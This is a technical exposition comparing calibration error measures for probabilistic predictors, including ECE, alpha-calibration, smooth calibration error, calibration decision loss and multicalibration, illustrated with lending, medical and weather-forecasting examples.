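Gopalan and Hu also interpret ECE by comparing the real world with an imagined one in which each applicant repays with exactly the probability that $f$ states. ECE is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event that involves only the confidence value and the outcome. For example, a random applicant has the value 0.9 and defaults with probability 0.005 in the imagined world and 0.02 in the real one, a difference of 0.015. The event with the largest difference combines every outcome that is more common than the model implies: repayment at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7,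 and default at 0.5 and 0.9. Its probabilities in the two worlds differ by 0.0465, which is the ECE.

### Alpha-calibration as MCE with an exclusion

If a predictor's MCE is at most $\alpha$, it is $\alpha$-calibrated with the whole population $S$ as the kept part $S'$. Conversely, a predictor that meets the definition with $S' = S$ has an MCE of at most $\alpha$. Alpha-calibration is therefore a bound on MCE after leaving out up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, and the smallest $\alpha$ for which a predictor is $\alpha$-calibrated never exceeds its MCE.

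A small alpha puts no limit on MCE. Suppose a test gives one patient in 1,000 a risk of 1 when her true risk is 0, and gives all the others their exact risk. MCE is 1, the worst possible, but ECE is only 0.001 and the test is 0.001-calibrated.

### From alpha to ECE and back

A small alpha does limit ECE. Let $f$ be $\alpha$-calibrated with kept part $S'$. For each $v$, let $k_v$ be the share of the population that has the value $v$ and lies in $S'$, and let $\beta_v$ be the share that has the value $v$ and lies outside it. The average error in the kept part of the level set is at most $\alpha$, and in the rest it is at most 1. Therefore

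$$s_v\,|v - r_v| \le \alpha\,k_v + \beta_v .$$

The $\beta_v$ add up to the excluded fraction $\beta \le \alpha$, and the $k_v$ add up to $1 - \beta$. Summing over all values gives

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le \alpha(1-\beta) + \beta \le 2\alpha - \alpha^2 .$$

The bound is the same as the one for accuracy in expectation, but it also covers errors that would cancel in an overall average. It can't be improved, because some classifiers reach it. Suppose 90 percent of people have the value 0.5 and a true probability of 0.4, and the other 10 percent have the value 1 and a true probability of 0. The smallest alpha is then 0.1, and ECE is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$, which equals the bound $2\alpha - \alpha^2$.

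*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) needs this conversion to compare learning algorithms whose guarantees use different measures. It relies on the remark by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues that alpha-calibration implies accuracy in expectation with tolerance $2\alpha$. This remark is not enough by itself, because accuracy in expectation does not guarantee a small ECE. The earlier predictor that assigns 0 or 1 to people who all have a true probability of 0.5 is perfectly accurate in expectation, but its ECE is 0.5. The paper's conclusion that the ECE is of the same order as alpha is still correct, because the sum over level sets supplies the missing step.

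For the opposite direction, suppose that ECE is at most $e$, and consider the people in level sets with a gap larger than $\sqrt{e}$. If they make up a share $b$ of the population, they contribute at least $b\sqrt{e}$ to ECE, so $b\sqrt{e} \le e$ and therefore $b \le \sqrt{e}$. This is Markov's inequality applied to the gap. Leaving these people out removes at most a fraction $\sqrt{e}$ of the population, and every remaining level set has a gap of at most $\sqrt{e}$, so the predictor is $\sqrt{e}$-calibrated.

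The square root is unavoidable. Suppose 10 percent of people receive a prediction of 0.5 but have a true probability of 0.6, and the predictor is exact for everyone else. ECE is then $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. If alpha is below 0.1, $S'$ cannot leave out this whole level set, and the members who remain still have a gap of 0.1. The smallest alpha is therefore $0.1 = \sqrt{0.01}$.

This example depends on everyone in the level set having the same true probability. The medical test from the previous section also has a gap of 0.1 for 10 percent of patients and an ECE of 0.01. But it is 0.01-calibrated, because the true risks in that level set vary. ECE is the same in both cases because it depends only on the calibration curve and the sizes of the level sets.

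Together the two conversions confine the smallest alpha to a range:

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \mathrm{ECE}} \;\le\; \alpha_{\min} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{ECE}} .$$

With an ECE of 0.01, alpha can be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.1, a factor of twenty. With the lender's ECE of 0.0465, alpha can be anywhere from about 0.024 to 0.216, and its actual value is 0.05. Guaranteeing an alpha of 0.01 from ECE alone requires an ECE of at most 0.0001.

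Higher powers narrow the upper end. Markov's inequality for the $q$-th power of the gap gives

$$\alpha_{\min} \le \mathrm{ECE}_q^{\,q/(q+1)} ,$$

so the exponent rises from 1/2 for ECE to 2/3 for $\mathrm{ECE}_2$, and to 1 for MCE. For the lender, $\mathrm{ECE}_2$ gives a bound of 0.178 in place of 0.216. The price is a weaker conversion the other way. At $\alpha = 0.05$, ECE is at most 0.0975, $\mathrm{ECE}_2$ can be as large as 0.229, and MCE can be 1.

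Converting between powers of the gap also affects how much data a guarantee seems to need. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* considers an algorithm that bounds the average squared gap in each of many groups. To bring this average down to $\rho$, the algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\rho^{-5}$. ECE can be as large as the square root of the average squared gap, so guaranteeing an ECE of at most $\varepsilon$ this way requires $\rho = \varepsilon^2$, and the number of examples then grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-10}$.

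A bound on ECE also limits what a user can lose by trusting the predictor. For any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, Gopalan and Hu compare a user who acts as if $f$ were calibrated with one who makes the best possible use of the same confidence values. The first user's average payoff is lower by at most $2\,\mathrm{ECE}$. Suppose a forecaster always announces a 50 percent chance of rain, the true rate is 60 percent, and a correct bet pays 1. Both bets look equally good, so a user may bet on dry weather and win 40 percent of the time instead of 60. The loss of 0.2 is twice the ECE of 0.1. For the lender's model, the loss is at most 0.093 in any such decision. If the lender knew only that alpha was 0.05, it could only bound the loss by 0.195.

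### Separate numbers for error and share

Gupta and colleagues, who keep the error and the exempt share separate, call a predictor $(\varepsilon, \alpha)$-calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] - f(X)\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $X$ is a random case and $Y$ its outcome. The predictor is fixed, so the probability comes only from the choice of the case, and it amounts to a share of the population. The condition requires that level sets with a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ contain at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the people.

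Every predictor is $(1, 0)$-calibrated and $(0, 1)$-calibrated, and a valid pair stays valid if either number increases. The only informative pairs are therefore those on the frontier, where neither number can decrease unless the other increases. The lender's model has six such pairs.

| Largest gap allowed, $\varepsilon$ | Share of applicants exempt |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.25 |
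| 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 |

In the second row, both numbers equal the model's alpha. In general, $(\alpha, \alpha)$-calibration is the stricter variant from the previous section, in which $S'$ must include all or none of each level set.

In probability theory, the standard name for this way of merging an error and a probability into one number is the Ky Fan metric, which is listed in Deza's *Encyclopedia of Distances*. The Ky Fan distance between two random quantities is the greatest lower bound of all $\varepsilon$ for which they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability less than $\varepsilon$. The stricter alpha is the Ky Fan distance between a random person's confidence value and the true rate in that person's level set.

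*RV Convergence* (2025) compares the probability of a large difference with an average-type distance $\rho$, the mean of $d/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the size of the difference. For every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,P(d > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; \varepsilon + P(d > \varepsilon) .$$

The two inequalities have the same structure as the conversions between ECE and alpha and lead to the same conclusion about limits. If a learner produces a sequence of ever better predictors, ECE tends to zero if and only if alpha does, though perhaps at a different rate. MCE can stay at 1 if the predictors keep assigning a completely wrong value to a shrinking group.

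A graph of the frontier brings the measures together. Put $\varepsilon$ on the horizontal axis and the share of people with a larger gap on the vertical axis. The result is a descending staircase. It reaches zero at MCE and crosses the diagonal at the stricter alpha, and the area under it is ECE. For the lender, the area is

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.70 + 0.01 \times 0.45 + 0.01 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.05 = 0.0465 .$$

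Gupta and Ramdas plot the complement, the share of people with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, and call the graph a validity curve. ECE is one minus the area under it.

Both conversions follow from the staircase, since the area under it is the ECE. A square with side $\alpha$ fits under the staircase, so $\alpha^2 \le \mathrm{ECE}$. The height is at most 1 to the left of $\alpha$ and at most $\alpha$ to the right, so $\mathrm{ECE} \le \alpha + \alpha(1-\alpha) = 2\alpha - \alpha^2$.

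### Exempt people and unlucky data

The phrase "with probability $1-\alpha$" can also refer to the random draw of the calibration data, rather than to a share of the population. A calibration method takes an existing classifier and a random sample of labelled cases, the calibration data, and returns an adjusted predictor $h$, which depends on the sample. Gupta and Ramdas distinguish two guarantees for such a method.

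Marginal calibration requires the gap at $h(X)$ to be at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over both the random person $X$ and the calibration data. Conditional calibration requires the gap to be at most $\varepsilon$ at every value of $h$ simultaneously, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the calibration data alone. It therefore guarantees an MCE of at most $\varepsilon$ with that probability.

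Two imaginary methods show the difference when $\alpha = 0.1$. Method A always returns a predictor that is exact for 90 percent of people and off by 0.5 for the other 10 percent. For 90 percent of possible samples, method B returns a predictor that is exact for everyone, and for the rest it returns one that is off by 0.5 for everyone. Both methods are marginally calibrated with $\varepsilon = 0$, but only method B is conditionally calibrated. A hospital that uses method A always gets a 0.1-calibrated predictor, but the errors may fall on the same community every time. If it uses method B, it will probably get an exact predictor, but it has a 10 percent chance of getting one that is wrong for everyone.

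Marginal calibration permits an inference of the form "with probability $1-\gamma$ over the data, $h$ satisfies" some property, although Gupta and Ramdas write that it does not. If the share of people with a gap above $\varepsilon$ averages at most $\alpha$ over all possible samples, then by Markov's inequality that share exceeds $\sqrt{\alpha}$ with probability at most $\sqrt{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, at least 90 percent of samples therefore produce a predictor whose gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for at least 90 percent of people.

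The two guarantees also need different amounts of data. Gupta and Ramdas analyse a method that sorts the calibration data by the classifier's score into bins of equal size, then uses the average outcome in each bin as the new confidence value. With ten bins and $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.1$, about 1,500 examples are enough for marginal calibration and 2,900 for conditional calibration. Under their bound, lowering the failure probability of the conditional guarantee from 0.1 to 0.01 takes only about 43 percent more examples, whereas halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many. More data does not, however, reduce the share of people for whom a fixed predictor is wrong.

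Empirical figures can also mix the two meanings. Gupta and Ramdas ran this method on records of credit-card defaults, with 100 random samples for calibration and testing. With 1,000 calibration examples, the estimated gap was at most 0.05 for about 79 percent of test cases, averaged over the runs. We can't tell from this average whether the estimated gap exceeded 0.05 for about a fifth of the cases in every run, or for many more cases in some runs than in others.

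A complete guarantee has separate numbers for the error, the share of people and the chance of unlucky data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, bound the average distance between an estimate and the true probability, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data. With $K$ possible combinations of recorded features and $n$ examples, the bound is $\sqrt{K/(2\delta n)}$. For 10 combinations, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 0.071. ECE can't exceed this average distance, so with probability at least 90 percent the estimate has an ECE of at most 0.071 and is 0.27-calibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues likewise use a separate symbol, $\xi$, for the chance that random outcomes are unrepresentative.

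### One number or two

A single number is enough when only the order of magnitude matters, and it makes proofs easier. ECE is at most twice alpha, so proving that alpha is small also proves that ECE is small. Two numbers are better when someone will act on individual confidence values.

In an example from Rothblum and Yona, a treatment's benefit to a patient who needs it is 19 times its harm to one who does not, so treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 0.05 or more. A predictor assigns a group of patients a risk of 0.04. If the predictor is perfectly calibrated, they should go untreated. If it may be slightly miscalibrated, the decision depends on how high their true risk could be, and a tolerance of 0.02 has very different implications for that under different measures of calibration error.

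| Guarantee | Highest true rate if the group is 10% of patients | Highest true rate if the group is 1% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| MCE at most 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ECE at most 0.02 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 0.02-calibrated | 0.248 | 1 |
| 0.02-calibrated, whole level sets only | 0.06 | 1 |
| Gap at most 0.02, except for 0.1% of patients | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For the larger group, ordinary alpha-calibration gives 0.248 because $S'$ may leave out a fifth of the group. Those patients could all be certain to fall ill, and the others could have an average risk of 0.06. If $S'$ must keep or remove whole level sets, it cannot leave out a group of 10 percent, but it can leave out a group of 1 percent. Only MCE or a separate, smaller exempt share protects the 1 percent group.

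Rothblum and Yona therefore derive separate treatment thresholds for ECE and MCE. Each threshold minimises the largest possible loss of benefit across all predictors within the stated error. When a missed case does much more harm than an unnecessary treatment, as here, the threshold can fall below 0.05.

The exempt share should therefore be smaller than the smallest group that will receive its own decision. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe a similar problem with prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome in, say, 90 percent of cases. If a laboratory follows up only the drug candidates with the highest predictions, the intervals may miss the outcome far more often among those candidates than overall.

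Merging the two numbers can also make a predictor look worse than it is. Gupta and Ramdas give a validity plot for a predictor with ten bins, each with about a tenth of the test cases. The gaps range from 0.0015 to 0.071, and the second largest is 0.039. The plot supports the statement that the error is at most 0.04 for 90 percent of cases. But if only whole level sets can be excluded, alpha is 0.071, the same as MCE, because excluding even the worst bin would remove about a tenth of the cases and raise alpha to about 0.1.

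Even the full frontier does not show which confidence values have the large gaps or whether the predictor is too high or too low there, as Gupta and Ramdas acknowledge. The lender could learn from the frontier that 5 percent of applicants have a gap of 0.30, but it would need the calibration curve to learn that these applicants have the highest scores and that the model overstates their chance of repaying.

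## Sensitivity to small changes in the predictions

Suppose half of a population has a true probability of 1 and the other half has a true probability of 0. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so its smallest alpha is 0. If it instead gives the first half 0.499 and the second half 0.501, each value changes by only 0.001, but there are now two level sets. The true rate is 1 in the level set at 0.499 and 0 in the one at 0.501, so both gaps are 0.501. Leaving out one level set would exclude half of the people and still leave a gap of 0.501 in the other, so the smallest alpha is now 0.501.

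A smaller shift hardly changes the result. If the values move by $\delta$, alpha is $0.5 + \delta$ for any $\delta > 0$, however small, and 0 only when $\delta$ is exactly 0. ECE makes the same jump. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a shift in the other direction, giving 0.501 to the people with a true probability of 1 and 0.499 to the rest. Alpha and ECE are then 0.499, although this predictor separates the two halves perfectly and the original one could not separate them at all.

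Rounding can therefore change whether a model passes. Alpha is about 0.5 when a developer reports these confidence values to three decimals, and 0 when they are reported to two.

Excluding a fraction of the population makes the jump smaller in some cases. Suppose 30 percent of people have a true probability of 1, the rest have 0, and everyone's prediction is 0.3. Making the two groups' predictions slightly different raises MCE from 0 to about 0.7 and ECE from 0 to about 0.42. Alpha rises only to about 0.3, because $S'$ can leave out the smaller group.

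### Models that rarely repeat a value

In the extreme case, everyone has a different confidence value and each level set contains one person. $S'$ can only keep or remove that person, so $f$ is $\alpha$-calibrated exactly when

$$|f(i) - p^*(i)| \le \alpha$$

for at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the population. Alpha-calibration then requires nearly correct probabilities for almost every individual, and no longer just for averages over groups.

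The earlier forecaster always announces a 30 percent chance of rain, although the true probability is 10 percent on half of the days and 50 percent on the other half. If the forecaster adds a different number of billionths to each day's forecast, alpha rises from 0 to about 0.2, even if the additions are random and unrelated to the weather.

Neural networks come close to the extreme case, and Błasiok and colleagues warn that ECE is likely to greatly exaggerate their miscalibration. Alpha is likely to do the same. Grouping nearby values into bins only partly fixes this, because both measures can still jump when predictions cross the edge of a bin.

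### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues start from the intuition that a predictor is nearly calibrated if a small change would make it perfectly calibrated. The distance from calibration is the smallest such change, averaged over the population:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) = \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim S}\,|f(i) - g(i)| ,$$

where $g$ ranges over all perfectly calibrated predictors on $S$. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, the nearest one gives everyone 0.5, so the distance is 0.001.

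ECE is also a distance to a perfectly calibrated predictor, namely the one that replaces each value with the true rate in its level set. In the example, this predictor gives 1 to the first half and 0 to the second, which is a long way from 0.499 and 0.501. Since dCE uses the nearest calibrated predictor instead, it can't exceed ECE, and the earlier bound on ECE gives

$$\mathrm{dCE} \le \mathrm{ECE} \le 2\alpha - \alpha^2 .$$

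An alpha-calibrated predictor is thus always close to a perfectly calibrated one. The converse fails because alpha can jump when the predictions change slightly. Suppose a measure is 0 for every perfectly calibrated predictor and never changes by more than $L$ times the average change in the predictions. Then its value for a predictor $f$ is at most $L \cdot \mathrm{dCE}(f)$, because some perfectly calibrated predictor lies at distance $\mathrm{dCE}(f)$ from $f$. In the example, alpha is 501 times dCE, and smaller shifts make the ratio arbitrarily large, so alpha does not meet this condition for any $L$.

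The weakness of dCE is that predictions and outcomes alone do not determine it. Błasiok and colleagues prove this with two populations. For example, suppose that in both populations, 500 people have a prediction of 0.4 and a true rate of 0.6, and another 500 have a prediction of 0.6 and a true rate of 0.4.

In the first population, everyone in a level set has the same true probability. The nearest calibrated predictor gives everyone 0.5, so the distance is 0.1. In the second, 100 of the people at 0.4 have a true probability of 1, 100 of those at 0.6 have a true probability of 0, and the other 800 people have a true probability of 0.5. Swapping the predictions for these two groups of 100 makes both level sets exactly calibrated. The swap changes the predictions for 20 percent of the people by 0.2, so the distance is at most 0.04. When all the predictions are within 0.01 of 0.5, the same construction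 gives a distance of 0.01 for the first population and at most 0.0004 for the second.

Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a lower and an upper distance, the smallest and largest dCE among all populations that produce the same pairs of confidence values and outcomes. They prove that the upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower one. For the predictor with 0.499 and 0.501, both distances are 0.001.

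### Calibration measures as restricted tests

The previous section compared the real world with an imagined one in which each outcome occurs with exactly the probability that $f$ states. Gopalan and Hu use this comparison to organise the whole field. A test is a rule for telling the two worlds apart from confidence values and outcomes. It amounts to a weight function $w$ that assigns each confidence value a number between −1 and 1, and its score is

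$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim S}\bigl[\, w(f(i))\,(p^*(i) - f(i)) \,\bigr] .$$

If $f$ is perfectly calibrated, every test scores 0. A measure of approximate calibration is the highest score within some family of tests, and different measures use different families.

ECE allows all weight functions. In the example, the best one is 1 below 0.5 and −1 above it, and it scores 0.501. Smooth calibration error (smCE), which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, allows only 1-Lipschitz functions, whose value changes by at most $|u - v|$ between any two confidence values $u$ and $v$. Between 0.499 and 0.501 these functions can change by at most 0.002, so the highest score is $0.5 \times 0.501 \times 0.002 = 0.000501$.

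Alpha-calibration fits this scheme only loosely. A test for a single predicted value, with $w = 1$ at that value and 0 elsewhere, multiplies the gap by the level set's share of the population. Alpha-calibration uses the gap alone, and its set $S'$ can exclude some people from all the tests.

Smooth calibration error is closely related to distance from calibration. If a prediction moves by $\delta$, then $p^* - f$ changes by $\delta$ and $w(f)$ by at most $\delta$, so the score changes by at most $2\delta$. Hence smCE is at most twice dCE. Błasiok and colleagues also prove that the lower distance is at most twice smCE, and together with their bound on the upper distance this gives

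$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{smCE} \;\le\; \mathrm{dCE} \;\le\; 4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}} .$$

With an smCE of 0.000501, dCE could be anywhere from 0.00025 to 0.127. This range is wide, but the two populations above show that no measure based only on predictions and outcomes can avoid a gap of this kind.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) describe the lower distance more simply in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*. Each person's confidence value and outcome form a point, and the lower distance is the smallest average distance these points must move to become perfectly calibrated. Moving a point's confidence value from 0.499 to 0.5 adds almost nothing to this average, whereas ECE treats the two values as unrelated.

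### What robustness gains

A robust measure is easier to estimate. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, cite a result that $n$ test cases are enough to estimate smCE with an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, regardless of how many different values the model produces.

Ordinary training can also keep smCE small without a separate calibration step. To see why, consider corrections that add $h(f)$ to each prediction, where $h$ is 1-Lipschitz. If $G$ is the largest reduction in expected squared error that such a correction can achieve, then

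$$\mathrm{smCE}^2 \le G \le 2\,\mathrm{smCE} .$$

In the example, the best correction merges 0.499 and 0.501 into 0.5. It reduces the squared error from 0.251001 to 0.25, so $G$ is about 0.001. Swapping the two values would reduce the error further, but $h$ would have to change too quickly.

Training that minimises squared error should already have made any correction that helps much. Fujisawa and Futami (2025) prove a version of this for training with an L2 penalty in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*. On the training data, smCE is at most $\sqrt{\lambda + e}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $e$ is the amount by which the optimiser misses the minimum. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ and $e = 0$, the bound is 0.01.

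The theorem makes the strong assumption that the class of models contains every corrected version of each of its models. Fujisawa and Futami prove that this assumption holds for one kind of kernel method with a single input. They show that it fails for the same method with several inputs, where their guarantee improves more slowly with more data. No comparable result can hold for alpha in general, because a model that gives everyone a different value has a small alpha only if it has nearly learned $p^*$.

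### Four desiderata

Gopalan and Hu list four properties that a notion of approximate calibration should have, and write that no known notion has all four. They say ECE has only the first, and smooth calibration has the first three.

First, approximate calibration should preserve the benefits of perfect calibration, above all that users can act on the predictions as if they were true. Alpha-calibration does this on average, because it limits the expected calibration error (ECE) and therefore the loss from trusting the predictor. It does not do this for a small group that lies entirely in the excluded fraction of the population.

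The second requirement is that a calibration measure can be estimated efficiently from a reasonable number of predictions and outcomes. Alpha-calibration does not meet it. In one respect it does worse than ECE, because even unlimited predictions and outcomes would not determine alpha, which also depends on how true probabilities vary within a level set. Distance from calibration has the same defect.

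Robustness to small changes in the predictor is the third, and the example with 0.499 and 0.501 rules it out for alpha.

Last, the notion should extend to more than two labels and remain efficient. Alpha-calibration is easy to define for ten labels by grouping people who receive the same ten probabilities. But even if the model rounds each probability to a multiple of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible combinations, compared with 11 for two labels, so most level sets would be tiny. Smooth calibration also has a problem with many labels, because it requires a lot of computation. According to Gopalan and Hu, tests based on low-degree polynomials remain efficient in that setting.

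Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, add a fifth property: forecasters who know the true probabilities should not be able to lower their measured error by announcing different ones. Suppose the weather repeats a three-day pattern in which the first day has a 0.5 probability of rain, the second is always dry and the third always wet. An honest forecaster announces 0.5, 0 and 1. Over many days, the share of wet days among those forecast at 0.5 will differ slightly from one half by chance.

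A strategic forecaster can remove this error. If the first day is wet, she forecasts 0.5 for the second day, which she knows will be dry. If the first day is dry, she forecasts 0.5 for the third day, which she knows will be wet. It then rains on exactly half of the days for which she forecast 0.5. When computed from outcomes, ECE, smooth calibration error and distance from calibration all give her a lower error than an honest forecaster, so a measure's robustness to small changes in the predictions doesn't prevent this. Haghtalab and colleagues propose computing smooth calibration error on a random subset of the days, which makes honesty optimal up to a constant factor. The original definition of alpha-calibration avoids the problem because it uses true probabilities, which give an honest forecaster an alpha of 0, but checking alpha-calibration against outcomes brings the problem back.

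### The cost for users with a threshold

Many users make decisions by comparing a confidence value with a threshold, so the difference between 0.499 and 0.501 can matter a great deal to them. In 2024, Hu and Wu introduced calibration decision loss (CDL), which is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose on average by acting as if $f$ were calibrated, compared with the best use of the same confidence values.

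The table compares the original predictor with the two shifted ones. The last row is for a user who bets on label 1 when the prediction is above 0.5, bets on label 0 when it is below 0.5, and tosses a coin when it is exactly 0.5.

| Measure | 0.5 for everyone | 0.499 if $p^*=1$, 0.501 if $p^*=0$ | 0.501 if $p^*=1$, 0.499 if $p^*=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest alpha | 0 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
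| Distance from calibration | 0 | 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Calibration decision loss | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |
| Correct bets | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The robust measures give the three predictors nearly the same values, although this user loses every bet with one of them. Gopalan and colleagues use the same comparison to show that a small smCE is not enough to protect decision makers. This qualifies the claim that smooth calibration has the first of the four properties.

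CDL is large even for the predictor in the last column. Suppose a correct bet pays 1 and the user can instead take a safe payment of slightly more than 0.501. A user who trusts the stated probabilities takes the safe payment every time. One who knew what the two values meant would bet and win every time, so trusting the predictor costs almost 0.499.

Alpha-calibration belongs on the same side of the trade-off as CDL. By the earlier bound on a user's loss, CDL is at most $2\,\mathrm{ECE}$, and Gopalan and Hu show that it is also at least $\mathrm{ECE}_2^2$. Combined with the conversions in the previous section, this gives

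$$\alpha_{\min}^3 \;\le\; \mathrm{CDL} \;\le\; 4\alpha_{\min} - 2\alpha_{\min}^2 ,$$

so in a sequence of ever better predictors, one tends to zero exactly when the other does. Dist­ance from calibration and smCE can tend to zero while CDL stays at 1.

At an alpha of 0.05, CDL can be anywhere from 0.000125 to 0.195. It is near the low end in an example from Gopalan and Hu, where the confidence values are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1 and each is too high by 0.05. Alpha and ECE are both 0.05, but CDL is at most 0.0026. A user with a single threshold decides wrongly only about people whose value is above the threshold and whose true rate is below it. These people make up about 5 percent of the population, and a wrong decision about them loses little because their true rate is within 0.05 of the threshold.

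The choice of measure therefore depends on the use. Distance from calibration and smCE suit a developer who needs a figure that rounding the predictions cannot change much, and smCE has the further advantage that it can be determined from a test sample. Both also suit users whose payoffs change gradually with the action they choose, such as a bank that sets an interest rate by the estimated risk. A small alpha or CDL protects anyone who acts when a prediction passes a cut-off, whatever the cut-off is, but this guarantee is hard to obtain and a tiny change to the model can destroy it.

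### Monotone corrections and added noise

Researchers have recently looked for measures between these extremes. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that no finite sample is enough to estimate CDL in general. They then replaced the benchmark, the best possible use of the confidence values, with the best result after a correction from a restricted family.

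Allowing only 1-Lipschitz corrections doesn't help, because such a function can cross a threshold any number of times if its waves are small enough. The resulting decisions can therefore still follow any pattern. Requiring corrections to preserve the order of the values helps, and the number of cases needed then grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. In the example, such a correction can merge 0.499 and 0.501 but not swap them, which reduces the loss from 1 to 0.501.

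This restricted loss is at most twice the highest score of any test that gives weight 1 to an interval of confidence values and 0 to the rest. Here the best interval contains 0.499 but not 0.501 and scores 0.2505, so the bound is exact. Interval tests have sharp edges, so this highest score still jumps when 0.5 splits into two values. But it stays close to zero for the rain forecaster who adds random billionths, because an interval that covers many days averages over those days.

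Gopalan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for isotonic regression, an old method that replaces each predicted value with its observed rate and merges neighbouring values whose rates are in the wrong order. With enough data, this method produces a single correction that is nearly as good as any other order-preserving correction for every decision of this kind. It would replace the predictions of the predictor that loses every bet with 0.5 for everyone, and those of the predictor that wins every bet with exact predictions of 0 and 1.

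Another approach keeps smCE and changes the user's behaviour. In their 2026 paper, Gopalan and colleagues add a random number between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ to each confidence value before the user acts on it. The user's loss, compared with the best use of the noisy values, is then at most of order

$$\sigma + \frac{\mathrm{smCE}}{\sigma} .$$

Choosing $\sigma$ near $\sqrt{\text{smCE}}$ makes the whole bound of order $\sqrt{\text{smCE}}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the user who lost every bet now wins 49.5 percent of them, and the best possible strategy based on the noisy values would win 50.5 percent. The comparison has to be with strategies that use the noisy values, because someone who saw the original ones could still win every time by betting the other way. When the original predictor was right, the noise reduces the user's wins from every bet to only 50.5 percent of them.

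## Calibration on many groups at once

Alpha-calibration on the whole population can exclude every member of a small enough community, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply it to many groups separately. Let $C$ be a collection of groups within the population. A predictor $f$ is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on $C$ if it is $\alpha$-calibrated on every group $S$ in $C$. Each group has its own kept part, so someone who belongs to several groups may be excluded from one and kept in another. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of each group can be excluded, however small the group is.

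### The lender's model on group G

Suppose group $G$ consists of all 50 applicants who get the value 0.9 from the lender's model and 50 of the 300 who get 0.1.

| Confidence value $v$ | Members of $G$ | True rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The 50 people at 0.9 are 5% of all 1,000 applicants, so an alpha of 0.05 is just enough to exclude them. They are half of $G$, where excluding them all would require an alpha of 0.5 and keeping any of them requires an alpha of 0.30. The smallest alpha on $G$ is therefore 0.30, and the model's alpha rises from 0.05 to at least 0.30 on any collection of groups that contains $G$.

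Larger groups have some protection even without their own condition. As with level sets, the people excluded at the population level make up at most a fraction $\alpha/\mu$ of a group with a share $\mu$ of the population. At $\alpha = 0.05$, this bound is half of $G$, but only a tenth of a group that contains half of all applicants.

Errors can also cancel between groups even when nobody is excluded. Suppose a predictor gives everyone 0.5. The true rate is 0.3 for young women and old men and 0.7 for old women and young men, and the four groups are equally large. The predictor is perfectly calibrated on women, on men, on the young and on the old, but it is off by 0.2 for each of the four combinations. To protect young women, $C$ must contain them as a group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* points out that recalibrating the predictor on each group in turn fails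 when groups overlap, because a person in two groups may need two different corrections.

### Which groups the collection may hold

The true probabilities $p^*$ are multicalibrated on every collection, with an alpha of 0. If $C$ contained every possible group, hardly any other predictor would qualify. One such group is all the people for whom $f$ exceeds $p^*$ by more than $\alpha$. Every level set in this group has a gap larger than $\alpha$, whichever members $S'$ leaves out, so $f$ is not $\alpha$-calibrated on it. Requiring each group to hold at least a share $\gamma$ of the population would not help much. Fewer than a share $\gamma$ of people could then have predictions that are too high by more than $\alpha$, and the same limit would apply to predictions that are too low. With $\gamma = 0.01$, at least 98 percent of people would need nearly correct individual probabilities, and no small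 sample is enough to learn these.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict $C$ to groups that a simple computation can identify from the recorded data. They motivate this with an auditor who looks at the outcomes and finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed these people's potential, or they may just have been lucky. The algorithm is at fault only if it could have identified them in advance, so the definition requires calibration on every group that the algorithm could have identified.

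Their examples of simple computations are small decision trees and conjunctions of four attributes, such as "under 30, self-employed, renting and without a previous loan". With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million such conjunctions. The groups may overlap, and they need not be defined by race, sex or any other protected trait. A random subset of the population doesn't belong in $C$, because its shortest description is usually little shorter than a list of its members.

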